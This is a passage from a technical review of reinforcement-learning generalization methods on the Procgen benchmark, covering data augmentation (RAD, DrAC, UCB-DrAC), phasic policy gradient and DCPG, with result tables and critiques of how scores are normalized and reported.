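and nothing makes this equal 1, even before any update. Suppose the agent stands before a saw and, looking at the original image, jumps or waits with probability 0.5 each. Jumping has an advantage of +2 and waiting −2. The correct estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, since a policy can't be better or worse than itself. Now recolour the image, and suppose the same network jumps with probability only 0.1. The ratio for jumping is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and the ratio for waiting is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.8 × (−2) = −1.6, although nobody has touched the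 policy.

PPO's clipping also fails. Suppose instead that the network jumps with probability 0.9 on the recoloured image. The ratio for jumping starts at 1.8, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the clipped objective does not favour making jumping more likely. The error can be worse for a bad action. If its probability was 0.01 on the original image and 0.5 on the altered one, the ratio is 50, and PPO applies the full penalty at fifty times the normal weight.

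Raileanu and colleagues also reject dividing instead by the old policy's probability on the altered image, which would make the ratio start at 1. They object that the agent chose its actions by looking at the original image, so the samples come from a different distribution.

The objection is right about PPO's objective, but RAD's objective is still meaningful. The −1.6 instead correctly estimates how well the agent would do in this state if it acted on the recoloured image. Improving that is reasonable if recolouring hasn't changed which action is best. The more serious, practical problem is that PPO's clipping assumes the ratios start near 1, and in RAD they can start far from it.

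Raileanu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training agents with grayscale and random convolution augmentations on Chaser, Miner and StarPilot. RAD did much worse than plain PPO. With the same augmentations, their own method, DrAC, did about as well as PPO or better.

### DrAC's two penalties

Their method is DrAC, short for data-regularized actor-critic. ("Actor" and "critic" are common names for the policy and the value function.) It computes PPO's objective on the original images only, and uses the altered images in two separate penalties. The first is for the policy:

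$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot|f(s))\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which is zero if they are identical. In the saw example, the probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. The second penalty is the squared difference between the two value estimates:

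$$G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2$$

The agent then maximizes

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

where α = 0.1, the best of six settings the team tried. For stability, only the outputs for the altered image receive gradients from the penalties. The answer for the original image serves as a fixed target, and the penalty pulls the other answer towards it.

The penalties assume that the alteration preserves both the best action and the value of the state. Flipping the image violates this assumption in a game with left and right moves, and cropping can violate it by removing an approaching enemy. In such cases, the penalties teach the agent to ignore information it needs.

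### Letting a bandit choose

Since the right augmentation varies by game, Raileanu and colleagues wanted the agent to find it during training. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines who must divide a limited number of pulls between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best. Here the machines are eight augmentations: those in Laskin's Procgen table. Before update t, UCB-DrAC picks the augmentation f with the highest value of

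$$Q_t(f) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(f)}}$$

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", Q is the average return that followed the last ten updates with that augmentation, and N is the number of times the bandit has chosen it. The second term favours augmentations the bandit has seldom tried, and c = 0.1 sets its weight. After the bandit chooses an augmentation, the agent makes a DrAC update with it, plays with the new policy and adds the resulting return to that augmentation's record. The bandit averages only recent returns, whereas an ordinary bandit would average over the whole history. An agent's returns rise as it improves, so old results would make early choices look worse than they are.

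The bandit settled on crop fairly early in Dodgeball. It took about 15 million of the 25 million steps to settle on color jitter in Ninja, because the augmentations had similar effects there at first.

The bandit uses only returns from training levels, whereas the team identified the best fixed augmentation for each game by its score on test levels. The comparison that follows therefore favors DrAC with the best augmentation over UCB-DrAC.

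### Sixteen games, ten seeds

Raileanu and colleagues trained every method in easy mode on 200 levels and ran each game with ten random seeds. They reported PPO-normalized return separately for training and test levels. This metric is a method's return as a percentage of PPO's on the same game, averaged over the 16 games.

Four of the comparison methods came from other teams. One, Rand-FM, perturbs the input with a random convolutional layer and regularizes the network's internal features. Another, IBAC-SNI, limits how much information about the image the network can keep and adds noise selectively. A third, Mixreg, trains on blends of two observations, which encourages outputs to vary smoothly between them.

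PLR changes which training levels the agent plays, not the images it sees. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, reasoned that an agent learns most from levels where its value estimates are wrong. After each episode, PLR scores the level by the average magnitude of the estimated advantages. It then picks high-scoring levels more often, along with levels the agent hasn't played for a while. Levels that the agent always solves or always fails get low scores, so it practices mostly on levels it solves only some of the time.

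| Method | Training levels, mean (%) | Test levels, mean (%) | Test levels, median (%) | Test spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| Rand-FM | 87.6 | 78.0 | 91.6 | 9.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | 103.4 | 102.9 | 86.2 | 8.6 |
| Mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 | 105.9 | 3.3 |
| PLR | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.1 | 5.8 |
| RAD, best augmentation | 109.1 | 131.3 | 114.2 | 9.4 |
| RAD, bandit's choice | 104.8 | 125.9 | 103.0 | 9.5 |
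| DrAC, best augmentation | 119.6 | 138.1 | 118.5 | 10.5 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 | 8.4 |
| DrAC, crop in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 | 114.0 | 11.0 |
| DrAC, random choice | 99.5 | 103.4 | 102.4 | 7.0 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 | 110.8 | 9.0 |
| DrAC, value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 | 110.6 | 8.5 |

UCB-DrAC scored highest on test levels, at 139.7%, but several of the differences between methods are small compared with the spread. If the spread is a standard deviation over the ten seeds, a difference between two of the augmentation methods has a standard error of about four points. In that case, UCB-DrAC's lead of 1.6 points over DrAC with the best augmentation is too small to distinguish from chance. DrAC's lead of 6.8 points over RAD, each with its best augmentation, is about one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive at most. RAD also had a better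 crop here than in Laskin's version, because Raileanu and colleagues padded the image by 12 pixels on each side before cropping it back to 64 × 64.

The evidence for the penalties is stronger when the bandit picks the augmentation in both methods. UCB-DrAC then leads RAD by 13.8 points, more than three standard errors. Both penalties seem to contribute, though the policy penalty has a larger effect on its own.

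The choice of augmentation matters more than any of this. Choosing one at random before each update lowered the score to 103.4%, barely above PPO. Two more elaborate methods also scored close to PPO: a recurrent network trained to pick the augmentation reached 105.3%, and learning the weights of a convolutional alteration from scratch reached 101.2%. But using crop in every game reached 132.7%, so most of the bandit's gain comes from avoiding bad augmentations. Its lead over crop alone is 7 points, again within one or two standard errors.

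Some of the baseline scores look wrong. IBAC-SNI averaged 4.8 on Heist's training levels and 9.8 on new ones, close to the maximum of 10. In Maze it went from 8.2 to a perfect 10.0. It's hard to see how an agent could score twice as high on levels it has never played, and Heist greatly raises IBAC-SNI's overall average, which is about 83% of PPO over the other 15 games. PPO's average on Dodgeball's test levels is listed as 11.7, but the published averages are only correct if it is 1.7. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) copied the scores, including this misprint.

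PLR also appears to do better in its creators' own experiments. Jiang and colleagues reported that it matched UCB-DrAC on test levels, and that the two methods together beat PPO by 76%. Combining them makes sense because UCB-DrAC changes the images, while PLR changes the order in which the agent trains on levels.

### Why 140% of PPO is not a smaller gap

UCB-DrAC's two averages, 118.9% on training levels and 139.7% on test levels, could give the impression that its agents did better on new levels than on familiar ones, or at least that the gap between the two had closed. Neither follows, because each percentage has a different denominator. Raileanu and colleagues also published raw returns, which make it possible to compute the gaps:

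| Game | PPO: train | PPO: test | PPO gap | UCB-DrAC: train | UCB-DrAC: test | UCB-DrAC gap | UCB-DrAC as % of PPO: train, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 13.2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 148, 242 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 | 24.7 | 5.1 | 35.3 | 30.2 | 5.1 | 118, 122 |
| Dodgeball | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 198, 276 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 97, 167 |
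| CoinRun | 9.3 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 102, 100 |

In Dodgeball, the test percentage is far above the training percentage, yet the gap widened from 2.5 points to 3.6. In StarPilot, the gap stayed at 5.1. Across all 16 games, it narrowed in ten, widened in five and stayed the same in one, though many of these changes are small enough to be noise. UCB-DrAC clearly improved play on new levels, partly by learning the games better overall and only partly by reducing the drop in score from training levels to new ones.

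PPO-normalized return also gives the most weight to games in which PPO does badly. BigFish, Plunder, Dodgeball and Heist account for about three quarters of UCB-DrAC's average gain, and its gain over the other twelve games averages about 12%. In Heist, UCB-DrAC's score of 4.0 is 167% of PPO's 2.4, but a trained blind agent gets 3.5, so PPO does worse than a blind agent and UCB-DrAC only slightly better. In CoinRun, a perfect agent would reach only 118% of PPO. The normalization that Cobbe and colleagues proposed avoids both problems by using fixed constants. By that measure, UCB-DrAC's BigFish agents went from about 0.08 to 0.22, which is a real improvement, but they still had not learned most of the game.

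Scores given as a percentage of PPO's are also hard to compare between papers, because PPO's own score varies. Trained on 200 levels of StarPilot, PPO averaged 20.3 for Laskin's team and 24.7 for Raileanu's. Laskin's team trained for 5 million fewer steps and listed a lower discount factor and a larger entropy bonus. Codebases can also differ in how they choose actions at test time.

### Swapping the background

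Raileanu and colleagues tested whether agents had learned to ignore the background, which can't be determined from a higher test score alone. They took observations from training levels and replaced only the background with one from another Procgen game, which left the right action unchanged. They then compared the agent's action probabilities before and after the change.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is zero when two policies agree. It averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. For scale, shifting the probabilities of two actions from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.10 or 0.15, depending on the base of the logarithm. So augmentation made agents less sensitive to the background, but a new background still changed UCB-DrAC's action probabilities considerably. Some of the new backgrounds contain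 trees or planets that an agent could easily mistake for obstacles, so the test is demanding.

A second measure compared how the network represented two playthroughs of the same layout with different backgrounds. For a given moment in the first playthrough, it found the moment in the second that the network represented most similarly, then searched back from there to the first. If the search returned to within one frame of where it started, the pair was "cycle-consistent", which suggests that the network represents the situation and not the scenery. Only a minority of pairs were cycle-consistent with each method: 20.5% for PPO, 24.4% for RAD and 27.7% for UCB-DrAC.

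These results show that augmentation reduces reliance on the background, but not that this explains the higher returns. The paper doesn't report how well agents play after the swap, and crop, the best augmentation in most games, doesn't alter colours.

### The best augmentation for each game

| Augmentation | Games in which it gave DrAC its best test score |
|---|---|
| Crop | BigFish, StarPilot, FruitBot, Plunder, Chaser, Dodgeball, Heist, Leaper, Maze |
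| Color jitter | Ninja, Climber, Miner |
| Random convolution | CoinRun, Jumper |
| Flip | BossFight |
| Rotate | CaveFlyer |

Ma and colleagues explain the pattern by how levels differ within each game. Climber's backgrounds vary a lot between levels, so it helps to make the agent insensitive to colour. Chaser's levels look much alike, so changing the colours helps little and cropping works better. In CaveFlyer, the same kind of scenery appears at many angles, which would explain why rotation helps there but hurts performance in most other games.

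This explanation is sensible but partly after the fact. Raileanu and colleagues found that their own intuitions about which augmentation would work best were often wrong. Ninja and Jumper look similar but have different best augmentations, while Miner resembles neither Ninja nor Climber but has the same best augmentation as both. Even the best augmentation may not help. In BossFight it was flip, although mirroring the screen should confuse left and right. DrAC with flip scored 7.5 on new levels, compared with 7.7 for plain PPO, so probably none of the eight augmentations helped.

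### New backgrounds and new layouts, tested separately

Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated two things that normally change together in Procgen. They trained agents on 200 levels that all had the same background. One test then used the training levels with new backgrounds, and the other used new levels with the old background. The scores below are multiples of PPO's, averaged over five runs and either six games (crop) or seven (random convolution):

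| Augmentation and method | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution, RAD | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Random convolution, DrAC | 0.88 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Crop, RAD | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Crop, DrAC | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1.52 |

DrAC with random convolution nearly doubled PPO's return on new backgrounds but reduced it on new levels. DrAC with crop had the opposite effects. An augmentation seems to help with the kind of variation it imitates. The standard test can't show this because it combines new layouts and new artwork in one score. RAD's return with crop collapsed even on training levels. Raileanu's team had got good results from RAD with a padded crop, whereas Ko and Ok kept a random rectangle of the image and filled the rest with zeros. Implementation details may therefore matter as much as the choice between RAD and DrAC.

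Ko and Ok also pointed out that an agent can reduce both of DrAC's penalties to zero by producing the same output for every image. PPO's objective normally prevents this, but it still conflicts with the penalties. They proposed saving a copy of the network and training the current one to match the copy's outputs on both original and altered images, so that it can't become invariant by losing its ability to play.

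Their version also works after ordinary training has finished. Agents that learned without augmentation and then spent 0.5 million steps on random convolution kept 98% of PPO's training return. On new backgrounds, they reached 2.11 times PPO's return, ahead of DrAC, which had used augmentation throughout. But in Chaser, crop helped the agent learn the game, so postponing it lost that benefit. Agents that stopped using augmentation early gradually lost the invariance they had gained.

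In this setting, UCB-DrAC could choose between crop and random colour changes, and it scored below PPO in both of the games reported in detail (3.5 against 4.1 on new levels of Heist, and 4.1 against 4.8 in Chaser). The differences are within the spread of the runs, but UCB-DrAC showed no sign of the large gains in the original comparison. One reason may be that it has to pick an augmentation at every update. Ko and Ok's bandit could also pick none, which it mostly did in Heist, and together with their gentler training method it scored 4.8 in Heist and 6.5 in Chaser. Their setting favours using no augmentation, since colour changes can't help an agent during training if the background never varies.

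### ADEPT and other work since 2025

DrAC is still a standard reference point. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes it as explicit regularization, meaning that the training objective encourages invariance directly instead of leaving it to emerge from varied data. Later methods have kept the form of the penalty and changed what it compares. In *Representation Convergence* (2025), two PPO agents start from different random weights and collect their own experience on Procgen, and a KL penalty pulls their policies together. Ideally, the agents pick up different accidental details, so making them agree favours real features of the game. IDAAC (2021) instead trains a policy to ignore irrelevant features without altering images.

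Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reused the bandit to choose how many passes to make over each batch of experience. More passes extract more from the data but give the network more chances to overfit to it. DrAC keeps PPO's usual three passes, while the team's method, ADEPT, chooses one, two or three before each update. One version uses the same UCB rule as UCB-DrAC, another draws from an estimated distribution of returns for each option, and a third cycles through the three numbers.

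ADEPT was tested on all 16 games with five seeds, added to PPO and to DrAC with the augmentation Raileanu found best for each game. With the UCB rule, DrAC needed about 69% of its usual computation and matched or exceeded its normal training score in several games, including BossFight, Chaser and CoinRun. Returns on test levels also rose for both algorithms.

The saving comes mostly from making fewer training passes. By the team's accounting, a training pass takes about three times as much computation as playing through the same steps. Play plus three passes therefore takes 10 units, and play plus an average of two passes takes 7, which matches the 70% the team measured for PPO with simple cycling. It's less clear that the bandit caused the better scores. Cycling without a bandit also improved both algorithms on test levels, and the UCB version with PPO used a single pass most of the time.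 The baselines always made three passes, so the gains may come largely from training less on each batch. The obvious control would be agents trained with one or two passes throughout.

Yuan and colleagues also tuned ADEPT's settings on Procgen and reported the best ones. The baselines didn't have this advantage in these experiments because they used fixed, published settings.

Other recent augmentation research has moved away from Procgen. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses random convolution and blends observations with photographs of unrelated places, but tests its agents on robotic manipulation and on a version of the DeepMind Control Suite that changes colours and backgrounds. The task stays the same in the control suite, so this test is closer to Ko and Ok's test with new backgrounds than to their test with new levels.

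## Phasic policy gradient: training the policy and value function in separate phases

In most Procgen experiments, the convolutional layers of a single neural network turn the image into a list of features, which feed two small final layers called heads. One head chooses the action and the other estimates the return still to come. Data augmentation changes the images that go into this network, whereas *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) changed the training schedule. Under the new schedule, training one head mostly stops interfering with the other through the weights they share. The paper's algorithm, PPG, became one of the strongest baselines on Procgen.

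### One network or two

Sharing a network lets the policy and value function use features learned from either objective. This is useful because they need much of the same information. In CoinRun, for example, both predicting the return and choosing actions require detecting the saws and chasms.

The drawback is that both objectives change the same weights. The experimenter has to choose how much the value error counts relative to the policy objective, and with any choice, progress on one can undo progress on the other. Sharing also more or less requires training both objectives on the same data the same number of times, although nothing suggests that the best number is the same for both.

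Separate networks avoid these problems but lose the shared features. Cobbe and colleagues compared PPO with shared and separate networks on Procgen and found that sharing was critical. They note that sharing often isn't necessary in tasks with low-dimensional inputs, and suspect that it matters in Procgen because the inputs are images and learning to interpret them is a large part of the task.

### The policy phase and the auxiliary phase

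PPG uses separate policy and value networks, but the policy network has an extra head that also predicts value. This auxiliary value head is used only to shape the policy network's features, not to choose actions or compute advantages.

In the policy phase, the agent plays 256 steps in each of 256 parallel games. The policy network then makes one pass over this data with PPO's clipped objective and entropy bonus. The value network, with weights φ, makes one pass to minimize

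$$L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s) - \hat V(s))^2\big]$$

where V̂(s) is a target computed from the rewards that followed and the value network's own later estimates. The algorithm stores every state with its target, and the agent plays again with the updated policy. After 32 rounds, the store holds about 2.1 million states.

The agent doesn't play during the auxiliary phase. The algorithm first records the current policy's action probabilities in every stored state, written π_old, and then trains the policy network, with weights θ, to minimize

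$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta(s) - \hat V(s))^2\big] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)]\big]$$

Here V_θ is the auxiliary head. Reducing its error trains the layers that the policy also uses to produce features useful for predicting value. The KL term is the copying penalty, which keeps the policy's behaviour the same while its features change. DrAC's policy penalty has the same form, but it compares one network's outputs for two images, whereas PPG's compares the outputs of two versions of the network for the same image.

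The weight β_clone is 1, which allows small drifts in the policy but strongly penalizes large ones. If the policy jumps or waits before a saw with probability 0.5 each, and a change in the features moves this to 0.45 and 0.55, the penalty is about 0.005, the same as the loss from a value estimate that is off by 0.1. A move to 0.1 and 0.9 would raise the penalty to 0.51, about the same as the loss from a value error of one standard deviation, since PPG rescales rewards so that discounted returns have a standard deviation of about 1.

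In this phase, PPG trains the policy and value networks for six passes over the store, with a separate loss for each. It then empties the store and begins a new policy phase. A run of 100 million steps contains fewer than 50 of these cycles.

This takes a lot of computation because each state goes through seven training passes in each of two networks, compared with three passes through one network in PPO. *Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG)*, a documentation page for the open-source reinforcement-learning library CleanRL, describes the algorithm as considerably slower than PPO. CleanRL's developers also found that several details in OpenAI's code that the paper doesn't mention were important for reproducing the results.

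### Which parts matter

Cobbe and colleagues compared PPG with a highly tuned PPO over 100 million steps, using three runs where feasible. PPG learned faster in nearly every game. They reported the results as learning curves and gave no average over the 16 games. They then varied the parts of the algorithm separately.

**Passes over the policy data.** One pass over the policy data was best or close to best for PPG in almost every game. PPO did best with three, out of a tested range of one to six, but each extra pass in PPO trains both the policy and the value function. PPO probably needs the extra passes for its value function and not for its policy. ADEPT improved PPO by choosing between one and three passes. The PPO sweep suggests that a constant one or two passes would not have done as well on the full distribution, but this may not hold on 200 levels, which an agent can overfit to.

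**Passes in the auxiliary phase.** The team tried one to nine. More passes generally helped, with little further gain after about six.

**Frequency of the auxiliary phase.** The team tested intervals of 2 to 32 policy updates between auxiliary phases, and performance suffered when the phases were too frequent. They suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy slightly despite the copying penalty.

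PPG uses separate policy and value networks, so it has about twice as many parameters as PPO. A single-network version blocks the value function's gradient from reaching the shared layers during the policy phase and lets it through during the auxiliary phase. This version did almost as well as the full algorithm, so most of the benefit must come from the timing of these gradient updates rather than from the second network.

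The auxiliary phase could help by giving the policy better features or by making the value network more accurate, which reduces the noise in the advantages. To test which matters more, the team stopped training the value network in the auxiliary phase and gave it more passes in the policy phase instead. PPG performed only slightly worse, and the team concluded that the shared features matter more in Procgen than the value network's extra accuracy.

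A later study, *PPG Reloaded*, found that PPG doesn't need heavy reuse of value data or infrequent auxiliary phases, the two choices people had credited for its success. PPG did equally well with little reuse and frequent auxiliary phases, provided the policy was suitably regularized and the data were diverse. This is compatible with the original measurements. If frequent auxiliary phases hurt because they disturb the policy, one can run fewer of them or regularize the policy more strongly, and Cobbe and colleagues had only tried running fewer.

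### What full-distribution scores measure

The original PPG experiments used the sample-efficiency protocol, in hard mode according to CleanRL's *Procgen and Learning to Generalize in RL*. They had no fixed set of training levels and no held-out test, so the main result isn't evidence of a smaller generalization gap.

The scores partly reflect generalization. Each game has 2³² levels, or about 4.3 billion, as an organizer of a later Procgen competition pointed out in the forum thread *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*. If each episode lasted 200 steps, an agent would play 500,000 levels in 100 million steps, around 0.01% of the total. It can therefore score only by using what it learned on other levels. Karl Cobbe made this argument in another thread, *Competition metric seems to favor sample efficiency over generalization gap*, writing that "the need to generalize is baked into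 the sample efficiency problem".

But full-distribution training can't show whether an algorithm is prone to memorizing levels, because memorizing is useless when levels are unlimited. With 200 levels, a network can learn to recognize a level from its background and recall how much reward is left in it. This makes its value estimates more accurate, and PPG's auxiliary phase would then train the policy's features to support this memorization. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced IDAAC, raises this objection to sharing value features with the policy. One could reasonably have predicted in 2020 that PPG would have a larger generalization gap than PPO.

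Researchers still use the full distribution to measure sample efficiency, as *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)* (2026) does when it compares a new policy-gradient method with PPO on eight Procgen games.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

PPG's first public trial with a limited set of levels was a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. AIcrowd hosted it, and more than 500 people in 82 teams took part. Teams submitted training code, which the organizers used to train a separate agent for each game, with 8 million steps and at most two hours on one V100 GPU. A warm-up round used only CoinRun. The next round used three public games and one hidden game, and the final used all 16 public games and four hidden ones that the organizers had built for the competition.

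The final had a sample-efficiency track, in which agents trained on the full distribution of levels, and a generalization track, in which they trained on 200 levels per game. Both tracks used the average normalized return on the full distribution as the score. The four hidden games together counted as much as the 16 public ones, which discouraged teams from tuning their code to the public games. Agents trained on each hidden game before being scored on it, so the hidden games tested whether an algorithm and its settings worked on a new game, not whether an agent could transfer from one game to another.

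The organizers picked 200 levels because the generalization gap with that many levels is neither too large nor too small in many games. They picked 8 million steps because PPO makes real progress by then but usually hasn't finished learning. A participant objected that the step limit mixes up sample efficiency and generalization, which the tracks were meant to separate, since an agent that learns faster will also score higher on new levels. Cobbe agreed, and wrote that with unlimited computing power the organizers would have trained the agents until they stopped improving.

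Modified versions of PPG won both tracks. In Amazon Science's *neurips reinforcement learning challenge winners announced*, the sponsor named Dipam Chakraborty and Nhat Quang Tran as winners of the generalization track and Adrien Gaidon and Blake Wulfe as winners of the sample efficiency track.

The reported scores call for some caution because the organizers did not follow their own rule of averaging finalists' scores over three training runs. In the thread *How were generalization scores calculated?*, a participant noticed that some teams had scored higher with 200 levels than with unlimited levels, which should be very unlikely. An organizer replied that the reported scores were the best of three evaluations. Using the best score favors methods with erratic results and could easily change the order of teams with similar scores.

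Both winning teams tuned the algorithm's settings, which made sense because the published settings would allow only three complete auxiliary phases in 8 million steps. Chakraborty and Tran made several other changes. Gaidon and Wulfe used data augmentation in the auxiliary phase but not in the policy phase, and also experimented with rescaling and reshaping the rewards. In RAD, altered images distort PPO's probability ratio. Restricting augmentation to the auxiliary phase avoids this problem because L_joint contains no such ratio. If the recorded probabilities come from the original images, the copying penalty also acts much like DrAC's policy penalty.

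The competition showed that good engineers could get strong held-out returns from PPG in a short training run. The teams differed in much more than the algorithm, so it was not a controlled comparison with PPO. A score on new levels alone also does not measure the gap between training and test performance.

### DCPG: delaying the critic

In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) ran the controlled comparison and proposed a successor to PPG. They suspected that the value network (the critic) memorizes its training data when it trains on many levels, because it gets less experience of each level in a fixed number of steps.

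To test this, they measured the critic's "stiffness". For two states s and s′, let g(s) and g(s′) be the gradients of the value loss. The stiffness is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s)^{\mathsf T} g(s')}{\|g(s)\|\,\|g(s')\|}$$

If the stiffness between two states is near 1, a training step that improves the critic's estimate for one also improves it for the other. If it is near zero, training on one state does not improve the estimate for the other, as one would expect from memorization. Moon and colleagues trained PPG agents on 1 to 200 levels for 8 million steps and found that, in most games, average stiffness fell as the number of levels grew.

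The measurement is suggestive, but stiffness would probably fall somewhat even without memorization, because states from 200 levels look less alike than states from one level, so their gradients should agree less. Training on more levels also makes agents better on new levels, so low stiffness can't simply mean poor generalization.

The team found more direct evidence that keeping the critic's value estimates low helps. They tried two standard ways of doing this in PPG: a lower discount factor for the critic (0.995 instead of 0.999) and a penalty on large estimates. Each raised PPG's PPO-normalized return by about 10 points on both training and new levels. But the estimates stayed too low even at the end of training, when an accurate critic would have been more useful.

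Their method, DCPG (delayed-critic policy gradient), restrains the critic early and lets it catch up. It uses one shared network and swaps which half of it learns. In the policy phase, the policy trains as usual while a penalty keeps the value estimates where they were:

$$C_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s))^2\big]$$

In the auxiliary phase, the value function trains on all the stored data while PPG's copying penalty keeps the policy where it was. Suppose the agent's average return on a level rises from 4 to 5 over the 32 rounds of a policy phase. The value function still estimates about 4 until the auxiliary phase begins. So its estimates are too low while the agent is improving quickly, and they become accurate as progress slows. Moon and colleagues observed this pattern in most games. DCPG's value function was also stiffer than PPG's at every number of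 levels in 12 of the 16 games.

This can be reconciled with the PPG paper, where more value training helped, because DCPG still makes six passes over the store. It leaves out only the training on small, recent batches, which fits the emphasis on diverse data in *PPG Reloaded*.

A further variant, DDCPG, adds a task to the auxiliary phase. A small extra network takes a state, an action and a next state, and is trained to detect when the algorithm has swapped in the wrong next state or the wrong action. Without the swapped actions, the network could succeed by checking that the two states look similar. In BigFish, where eight of the nine distinct actions are wrong at any moment, a network trained only on swapped states classified about seven wrong actions as valid, while DDCPG's network classified fewer than one as valid.

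### PPG and DCPG on held-out levels

Moon and colleagues trained all the methods in easy mode on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs each, and tested them on 100 unseen levels. The last two columns below show their published returns, rescaled with the fixed constants from the Procgen paper and averaged over the 16 games.

| Method | Training levels (% of PPO) | New levels (% of PPO) | New levels (normalized) | Gap (normalized) |
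|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| PPG | 136.7 | 160.3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| DCPG | 148.9 | 184.5 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| DDCPG | 152.7 | 202.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

PPG is clearly better than PPO on unseen levels. It also beat PLR, which scored 130.0%, and UCB-DrAC, which scored 120.7% here but 139.7% in its creators' tests. DAAC, a simpler variant of IDAAC, scored 136.7% with the same settings in every game.

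However, PPG did not shrink the gap between returns on training levels and new ones. Its gap was wider than PPO's in 12 games and narrower in four, though many of the differences were tiny. In BigFish, PPO scored 11.0 on training levels and 3.4 on new ones, a gap of 7.6. PPG scored 24.1 and 16.4, a gap of 7.7, and DCPG's gap was 9.7. PPG looks better in relative terms, since its agents kept about two thirds of their training return on new BigFish levels, while PPO's kept less than a third. PPG improved play on new levels mainly by improving play in general. At least at this scale, it did not transfer mostly level-specific tricks to the policy, as had been feared.

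DCPG's lead over PPG also depends on how scores are normalized. It is 24 points as a percentage of PPO's score but less than 0.03 with fixed constants, because more than nine tenths of the 24 points come from BigFish and Dodgeball, where PPO scores very little. The gain in those two games is large and real (Dodgeball went from 3.6 to 6.7), but the percentage overstates the general improvement. DCPG beat PPG in nine games, lost in six and tied in one.

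Moon and colleagues also tested why DCPG outperforms PPG. They gave DCPG a second value network, trained as in PPG, to compute the advantages, so that the delayed critic only shaped the policy's features. This version scored 174.4% on new levels, between PPG and DCPG. More than half of DCPG's gain over PPG therefore seems to come from better features.

Researchers still build other methods on PPG, as in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reimplemented both PPG and DCPG. In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) added PLR to PPG on ten games with 200 training levels, and found that PLR did worse than choosing levels at random. With three value passes in the policy phase instead of one, PLR only matched random choice. They think this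 is because PLR picks levels by the size of the critic's errors, so it needs an up-to-date critic. When they made PLR use increasingly old value estimates with ordinary PPO, its advantage over random choice nearly disappeared. If they are right, PLR would work even less well with DCPG, whose critic is deliberately out of date.

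## Policies trained to ignore irrelevant features, and the case for exploration instead

PPG and DCPG both use value prediction to shape the features the policy relies on. Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus objected that this could teach the policy to recognize individual levels. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they proposed two algorithms, DAAC and IDAAC, that are designed to keep level-specific information out of the policy. Two papers from 2023 emphasize exploration instead, one while the agent plays new levels and the other while it trains.

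### Two Ninja levels

The argument starts from a pair of levels in Ninja, where the only reward is 10 for reaching the mushroom. Both levels open on the same scene in different artwork, and the best action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. With the usual discount factor of 0.999, the values of the two opening states are

$$V_1 = 10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad V_2 = 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

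A network that used only the features relevant to play would have to give both states the same value, which would be slightly wrong for each. A network can estimate both values more accurately by also using the background color, which is black in the first level and blue in the second. The background doesn't affect the distance to the mushroom, but among the training levels a black one predicts a higher return. If the policy shares the network, it also receives these features and may base its actions on them, which doesn't help on unseen levels.

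A difference of 0.25 looks too small to do much damage. The incentive is probably stronger earlier in training, when the agent reliably finishes some levels and reliably dies in others, so recognizing the level improves accuracy by nearly 10 points.

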